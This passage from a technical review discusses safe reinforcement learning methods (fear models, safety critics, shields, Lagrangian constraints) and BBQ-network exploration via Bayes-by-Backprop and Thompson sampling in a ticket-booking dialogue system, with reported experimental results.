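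Two methods from 2020, *Learning to be Safe* and Recovery RL, used a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk that a given action in a given state leads to failure. Unlike the fear model, a safety critic can distinguish a safe action from a fatal one in the same state, and the agent can use it to reject an action before taking it. Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk is too high.

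Safety critics and the fear model share a difficulty, because the risk they estimate depends on what the agent does next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) analyses this problem in Recovery RL. If failure has a cost of 1, discounted by a factor γ at each step, and is certain within H steps, then the discounted cost is at least γ^(H−1), or about 0.66 for γ = 0.9 and H = 5. A safe state has a cost of zero under the best policy, but a poor policy may fail from that state often enough to raise the estimate above this threshold. Recovery RL then treats the safe state as a dead end and keeps the agent away from it.

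In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave the agent examples of danger in advance. They trained a memory network on 38 short image sequences that approached a fatal event and 38 that did not. The agent then received a penalty whenever its last three observations were similar enough to the dangerous sequences. It had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal and stay out of the road. Stepping into the road ended the episode but carried no explicit penalty.

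Over five runs of 1,000 episodes, a PPO agent without fear lasted an average of 115 out of a possible 150 steps per episode. Adding a fear penalty raised the average to 129 steps when the penalty required only a loose resemblance and to 135 with an intermediate threshold, but a strict threshold lowered it to 108. All of these agents reached the goal rarely, if at all. Their average reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that had an optimal policy to learn from.

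Sanchez and colleagues also tested an older fear signal based on single images. Agents using it lasted only 61 steps. The signal produced a small penalty almost everywhere, so the agent did best by ending the episode quickly.

### Penalties, constraints and filters

*FAITH* (2026) describes the general weakness behind the Seaquest result, which is that safety competes with reward when it is part of the training objective, and an update that improves one can undo progress on the other. This also applies to constrained methods, in which the designer sets a limit on danger instead of a fixed penalty. The usual Lagrangian version still subtracts a penalty, but training raises its weight, λ, while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it afterwards. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but the agent may break the limit many times before λ is high enough.

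Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, combined such a constraint with expert help. Their fear signal is a weighted average of the predicted probability of a safety violation and the predicting model's uncertainty. If the signal exceeds a threshold, an expert policy takes over the car, and the agent later learns from the expert's actions. The threshold drops in unfamiliar situations, so the expert steps in sooner.

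The trained agents drove through 100 traffic scenarios that had been altered to be more dangerous. The new agent collided in 13.2 percent of them, SAC (a standard method without a fear signal) in 43.8 percent, and an earlier fear-inspired method in 29.0 percent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fear signal, because only the new agent had an expert to learn from.

An action filter, or shield, changes the agent's actions without changing its objective. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, applied a shield to options, which are short sequences of actions such as driving to the next crossing. Their safety critic estimates the probability that an entire option stays safe. For each step, it multiplies the probability that the step is safe by the estimated probability that the rest of the option is safe, or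 by 1 if the option ends there. An option with four steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being safe, has about an 81 percent chance of staying safe throughout.

The shield then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's safety and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If an agent is equally likely to choose an option that is 81 percent safe and one that is 10 percent safe, the shield lowers the probability of choosing the second from 50 to 11 percent. Each option always follows the same internal rule, so its safety does not depend on how the agent chooses among options. This removes much of the ambiguity in the fear model's scores.

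Ascari and colleagues tested the shield in a simulated city where the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians. They averaged the results over ten training runs. On the larger map, a critic trained in advance kept violations close to zero. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, the agent committed 87 percent fewer violations than an unshielded agent that also chose among options, and 83 percent fewer than a Lagrangian agent. The shielded agents also quickly learned an optimal route. However, the critic learned from noiseless sensors and from hand-written safety rules that Ascari and colleagues assumed were correct.

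*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar advantage. A shielded PPO agent stayed safe throughout training and outperformed two constrained methods in every case study. The constrained agents appeared to learn the safety limit but failed to maximise the reward. Where the shortest route was dangerous, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one because it had to find a detour.

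Shields usually need more knowledge than intrinsic fear does. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists the usual sources of this knowledge as a model of the environment, a set of states known to be safe, or an outside supervisor. Intrinsic fear needs only a detector that recognises a catastrophe after it happens, so it can be used where nobody can write the rules in advance. It is unclear how much safety a designer gives up in exchange, because none of the comparisons by Ascari, Hu, Sanchez and their respective colleagues included intrinsic fear.

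*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining penalties during training with a strict filter on the actions the agent carries out. Penalties alone suit simulations and cases where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Where a single violation would be catastrophic, the review favours hard limits, even though they require accurate models and can make the agent overcautious.

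## BBQ-networks: exploration guided by uncertainty in a dialogue system

Intrinsic fear changes what an agent learns from its experience, but the agents in those experiments still explored with ε-greedy. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2017) developed the BBQ-network for their ticket-booking system, and it changes how the agent explores.

### The booking task

A language module converts each user message into an act, such as a request, and a list of slots, such as the film, city or starting time. A state tracker records which slots the user has filled and counts the matching database entries. It then gives the agent a state of 268 numbers, which encode the latest user and agent acts, the filled slots, the number of turns and the database counts.

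The agent picks one of 39 actions. A few are general, such as greeting the user or confirming an answer, and the rest are for requesting or supplying the value of a slot. If the agent decides to tell the user the theatre, the tracker fills in the name and another module writes the sentence. The agent earns 40 points for a booking that satisfies the user, and loses 10 for a failed conversation and 1 for every turn.

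In one successful conversation shown in the paper, the agent asks for the city, theatre, number of tickets and time, and then books. An agent choosing uniformly at random among 39 actions would ask those four questions, in any order, and then book about once in 3.8 million attempts. Longer conversations allow more chances, but Lipton and colleagues report that a randomly exploring agent never succeeded in thousands of dialogues. Useful questions earn no reward by themselves, so such an agent cannot distinguish them from useless ones. It can learn only that each turn loses points, which favours giving up early.

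### Bayes-by-Backprop

To explore more effectively than by acting at random, an agent needs a way to identify which of its value estimates are unreliable. A DQN has one number for each weight, so it produces one estimate for each action. The BBQ-network gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It learns both with Bayes-by-Backprop, a method Charles Blundell and colleagues published in 2015.

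Before training, every weight has the same distribution, the prior, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ_p that the designer chooses. Training then looks for the distribution q over the weights w that minimises

KL(q ‖ p) − E_q[log p(D | w)],

where p is the prior and D is the set of training examples, each pairing a state and action with its target. The second term measures how badly the network fits the targets, averaged over weights drawn from q. If the errors are Gaussian, it is the familiar squared error up to scaling and a constant. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. For a single weight it equals

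log(σ_p/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2σ_p²) − 1/2.

This penalty is zero when the weight still has its prior distribution, and it rises as the mean moves away from zero or the distribution narrows. For example, narrowing the distribution to a tenth of its prior width adds about 1.8 to the penalty. Narrowing reduces the total loss only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so the distribution becomes narrow for weights that the data determine closely and stays wide for the others.

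The method computes gradients by expressing each weight as μ + ση, where η is random noise from a standard normal distribution. With the noise held fixed, the loss depends smoothly on μ and σ, so ordinary backpropagation can adjust both. One draw of the noise per training batch is enough.

The result only approximates the correct distribution. It treats the weights as independent, and Lipton and colleagues concede there is no reason to believe they are.

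### Thompson sampling

On every turn, the agent draws one complete set of weights from q, uses them to compute the values of all 39 actions, and takes the action with the highest value. This is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent's probability of picking an action equals the probability that the action is the best one under its current beliefs.

Suppose the agent estimates one action's value at 10 with a standard deviation of 1 and another's at 8 with a standard deviation of 3. If the estimates are independent, Thompson sampling tries the second action about 26 percent of the time. If experience then confirms the value of 8 and shrinks its standard deviation to 0.5, the share falls to about 4 percent. ε-greedy would keep trying the second action at a rate that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned about it. Lipton and colleagues also tried adding random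 actions to Thompson sampling but found no benefit.

As in many DQNs, the target for each update comes from a frozen copy of the network that the agent refreshes periodically. Lipton and colleagues compared drawing the frozen copy's weights at random with using their means. Using the means takes less computation and avoids adding noise to the targets early in training, when the weight distributions are still wide.

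Drawing new weights on every turn is questionable. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, warn that this can be extremely inefficient, because an agent may have to follow one plan for many steps before it learns anything. An agent that redraws its weights can start a promising sequence of actions under one set of beliefs and abandon it under the next. Their agent has several output heads, each with its own value estimates, and follows one randomly chosen head for a whole episode.

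They tested this on a chain of N states that an agent has to cross to reach a large reward. A method that does not coordinate its exploration over several steps needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which is about half a million for N = 30. Only the agent that kept one head per episode did well on long chains, and an otherwise identical agent that switched heads at every step did not. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives a similar example, in which one draw per episode cuts the learning time from the order of 2^N episodes to the order of N.

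A ticket booking takes only a few turns, so redrawing the network's weights each turn probably does less harm there than on a long chain. Lipton and colleagues do not report results for a BBQ agent that kept one draw for a whole dialogue, which would have shown whether redrawing hurts.

### Replay buffer spiking

Thompson sampling alone did not solve the booking task. The initial distributions favour no action over another, so a new BBQ agent also acts uniformly at random. It cannot become more certain about a reward it never encounters. In the first version of the paper, *Efficient Exploration for Dialog Policy Learning with Deep BBQ Networks* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016), failure brought a reward of 0, and the networks came to predict a value of 0 for every action in every state.

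The remedy is replay buffer spiking. Before training, Lipton and colleagues filled the buffer with 100 dialogues from a simple rule-based agent that asks for one slot after another and succeeds 18.3 percent of the time, so the buffer starts with about 18 successful bookings. The last transition of each successful booking gives the final action a target of 40. Once the network has learned that value, the question just before the final action gets a target of about 39, and the reward spreads back through the conversation in this way.

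Unlike imitation, spiking does not train the agent to copy the rules. Q-learning can use transitions from any policy, so the added dialogues only have to show that a large reward exists and where it is. Lipton and colleagues found that one successful dialogue could be enough to start the learning, and that no method ever succeeded without any.

With 1,000 planted dialogues, the best BBQ agent learned quickly but performed worse in the long run than with 100. Agents held 50 new dialogues per round of training, so 1,000 planted dialogues equal 20 rounds of data from a poor policy. Lipton and colleagues suggest discarding the planted dialogues once the agent performs well enough, but they did not test this.

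### Results with simulated and human users

The agents trained with a program that simulates a customer who wants a particular booking and adds random mistakes, as a speech recogniser might. In the full-domain test, every slot was available from the start and training lasted 400 rounds, or 20,000 dialogues. In the domain-extension test, the agents started with only the essential slots, gained a new one every ten rounds after round 40, and stopped training after 200 rounds. When a slot appears, the BBQ-network gives the new input weights their full prior width, so the agent is uncertain about the new slot but still confident about the old ones.

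Some agents also received a curiosity bonus from VIME, an earlier method that rewards transitions that change the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. The table gives the success rates that Lipton and colleagues measured over 10,000 simulated dialogues after training, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Full domain | Domain extension |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, targets from mean weights | 50.3% | 68.5% |
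| BBQ, targets from sampled weights | 48.8% | 67.2% |
| BBQ with curiosity, mean weights | 48.6% | 68.1% |
| BBQ with curiosity, sampled weights | 49.4% | 71.2% |
| DQN with curiosity (better of two versions) | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| DQN, ε-greedy | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| DQN, Boltzmann exploration | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| DQN, bootstrapped | 25.2% | 31.7% |

Boltzmann exploration picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. Osband and colleagues' bootstrapped DQN gave no advantage here, despite its success on long chains.

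The four BBQ agents perform similarly, so most of the gain comes from the uncertainty over weights. In the full domain, curiosity helped the DQN considerably but did not help the BBQ agents. The BBQ agents also did better in the extension test than in the full domain, after half as many dialogues. Starting with few slots may have made early successes easier to find.

Judging by the average rewards, the DQN probably ended many conversations before it had the information it needed. In the full domain it earned 0.9 points per dialogue, against 10.7 for the best BBQ agent. If these are undiscounted totals, the success rates imply that turn penalties subtracted only about 2.6 points per dialogue from the DQN's reward and about 4.4 from the BBQ agent's. A booking usually takes more turns than a 2.6-point penalty implies.

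The comparison may have favoured the BBQ agents because the DQNs trained with dropout, which switches off half of the hidden units at random. Lipton and colleagues used dropout because the BBQ-network has a built-in safeguard against overfitting and they wanted to give the DQNs one too. Dropout had performed comparably in supervised learning, but it may hurt a Q-network, and the paper reports no DQN without it. However, they chose the shared settings, such as the learning rate, to suit the DQN.

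They then tested the trained agents on people recruited from their own institution. Each person received a booking goal, talked to one of six agents chosen at random, and rated the conversation from 1 to 5. The 398 sessions compared three pairs of agents, each a DQN and a BBQ agent. In the first pair, from the full domain, the BBQ agent had a significantly higher success rate and significantly better ratings. The second pair came from the extension test before any slots had been added. Both agents succeeded in about 45 percent of simulated dialogues at that point, and people found no clear difference between them either. In the third pair, from after the extension, the BBQ agent was significantly better on both measures.

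With about 66 sessions per agent, success rates must differ by roughly 17 percentage points for the difference to be significant, so the gains were large. They also show that the advantage does not depend on quirks of the simulator. But the users were colleagues with assigned goals rather than customers. The agents had also finished learning before the test, so it compares the policies that exploration produced and does not measure the burden that exploration would have placed on real people.

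### Later tests of Bayesian exploration

Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić, a group at Cambridge, soon tried the method on a different task. *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (2017) compares several ways of estimating uncertainty in a system that recommends restaurants, with 14 actions and a simulated user. The benchmark was GP-SARSA, which estimates uncertainty with Gaussian processes and learns from few dialogues but needs much more computation as data accumulate. Lipton and colleagues could not get Gaussian processes to work on their own task because memory use grew too large after about ten rounds.

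The BBQ-network was the only neural method to match GP-SARSA in both learning speed and final performance. Bootstrapping and two forms of dropout did not learn faster than ε-greedy. Tegho and colleagues also trained the agents on user input with a 15 percent error rate and tested them at 45 percent. GP-SARSA performed best, followed closely by the BBQ-network. These results are averages of only three runs, but they support the original finding on a task that Lipton and colleagues did not design.

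Bayes-by-Backprop did much worse in a later comparison. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) tested more than 50 versions of exploration algorithms on contextual bandits, problems in which each decision earns an immediate reward and doesn't affect later situations. The three versions of Bayes-by-Backprop had average ranks between 34 and 40, whereas neural networks with ε-greedy ranked around 23 or 24.

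To find the cause, Riquelme and colleagues applied the method to a linear model, where they could compute the best independent Gaussians exactly. Bayes-by-Backprop improved with more training but never matched the exact solution. Treating the weights as independent mattered far less than stopping the training too early. An agent that acts on half-trained uncertainty estimates collects poor data, which then harm its next estimates.

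This may explain why the method did well in dialogue. Lipton and colleagues trained for several passes over the data after every 50 conversations, more than is usual for a DQN, because extra computation mattered less than failed dialogues. The method looks less attractive where decisions come quickly and training has to keep up.

Riquelme and colleagues had better results with a simpler design, which trains an ordinary network and estimates uncertainty only for the weights of its last layer, where an exact formula exists. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2018) tested this design on 15 Atari games, drawing new last-layer weights about once per episode. The agent outscored a double DQN, an improved DQN with ε-greedy exploration, in all 15 games, and the median ratio of their scores was about 2.9. These results make a strong case for exploring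 by Thompson sampling in Atari, but the agent estimates uncertainty differently from the BBQ-network.

### Efficient exploration and safe exploration

Lipton and colleagues treat failed dialogues as harmful because each one takes up a paid tester's time during testing, and after release it loses a sale and may damage the service's reputation. An agent that needs fewer conversations to learn causes fewer of these failures. Tegho and colleagues also object to ε-greedy because it subjects users to random choices. Efficient exploration reduces the total harm when every failure is small and each conversation starts afresh.

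Theorists measure efficiency by regret, the total reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. For a simplified algorithm with a linear Q-function and one draw per episode, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar prove that expected regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. Between episode 100 and episode 10,000, the bound on the total loss rises about tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per episode falls to about a tenth. The proof assumes that expected returns lie between 0 and 1 and that another episode always follows. A helicopter crash violates both assumptions if the loss is far greater than that of one bad flight and the helicopter can't fly again.

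Thompson sampling does not account separately for irreversible harm. The agent avoids an action once it is confident that the action's value is low, but it may try an unfamiliar action because its value is uncertain. If a familiar action is worth 2 and an untried one has an estimated value of 0 with a standard deviation of 10, the agent tries the unfamiliar action 42 percent of the time, whether the undiscovered bad outcomes are lost bookings or injuries. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar point out in an appendix that, of two actions with the same average estimate, the more uncertain one may be less safe. A cautious agent would count that uncertainty against the action, but Thompson sampling can lead the agent to try the action because of it. Lipton and colleagues propose robotics as a future application because exploration is expensive there, but a robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than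 a failed booking.

Better exploration does not prevent forgetting either. In the Atari game Atlantis, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar's agent played one episode so long that it filled half the replay buffer. The agent became excellent at the later part of the game but worse at the beginning, and it lost several games before it recovered.

Bayes-by-Backprop could even add a cause of relapse. A weight's distribution stays narrow only while the training data require it. Once falls off the cliff in Adventure Seeker have left the buffer, the prior term would tend to widen the distributions of weights that mattered only for predicting those falls. The agent would become uncertain about the edge again and might return to explore it. Lipton and colleagues mention that in 2017 James Kirkpatrick and others instead used uncertainty about weights to reduce forgetting in deep Q-networks.

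The two methods are compatible in principle. In the 2016 intrinsic fear paper, Lipton and colleagues tested only ε-greedy exploration, but wrote that their techniques apply equally to Thompson sampling. The fear penalty is applied to the learning targets, so a BBQ-network could train on penalised targets without any other change. The penalty would discourage the agent from exploring near known catastrophes. But the fear model has no examples of dangers the agent has never met, and an agent using Thompson sampling is most likely to experiment in unfamiliar situations.

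Replay buffer spiking could supply some of the missing examples. A designer with records of accidents could add them to the danger buffer before training, so that the fear model could learn from them before the agent has an accident of its own. The fear model trains on balanced batches, so later experience would not dilute these examples.

A designer can also restrict the available actions directly. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives the example of a driver learning the fastest route to work while some roads are closed. The algorithm still samples a model but picks the best action from those currently allowed, and it remains effective. A shield could supply the list of allowed actions if someone knows enough about the dangers to write it.
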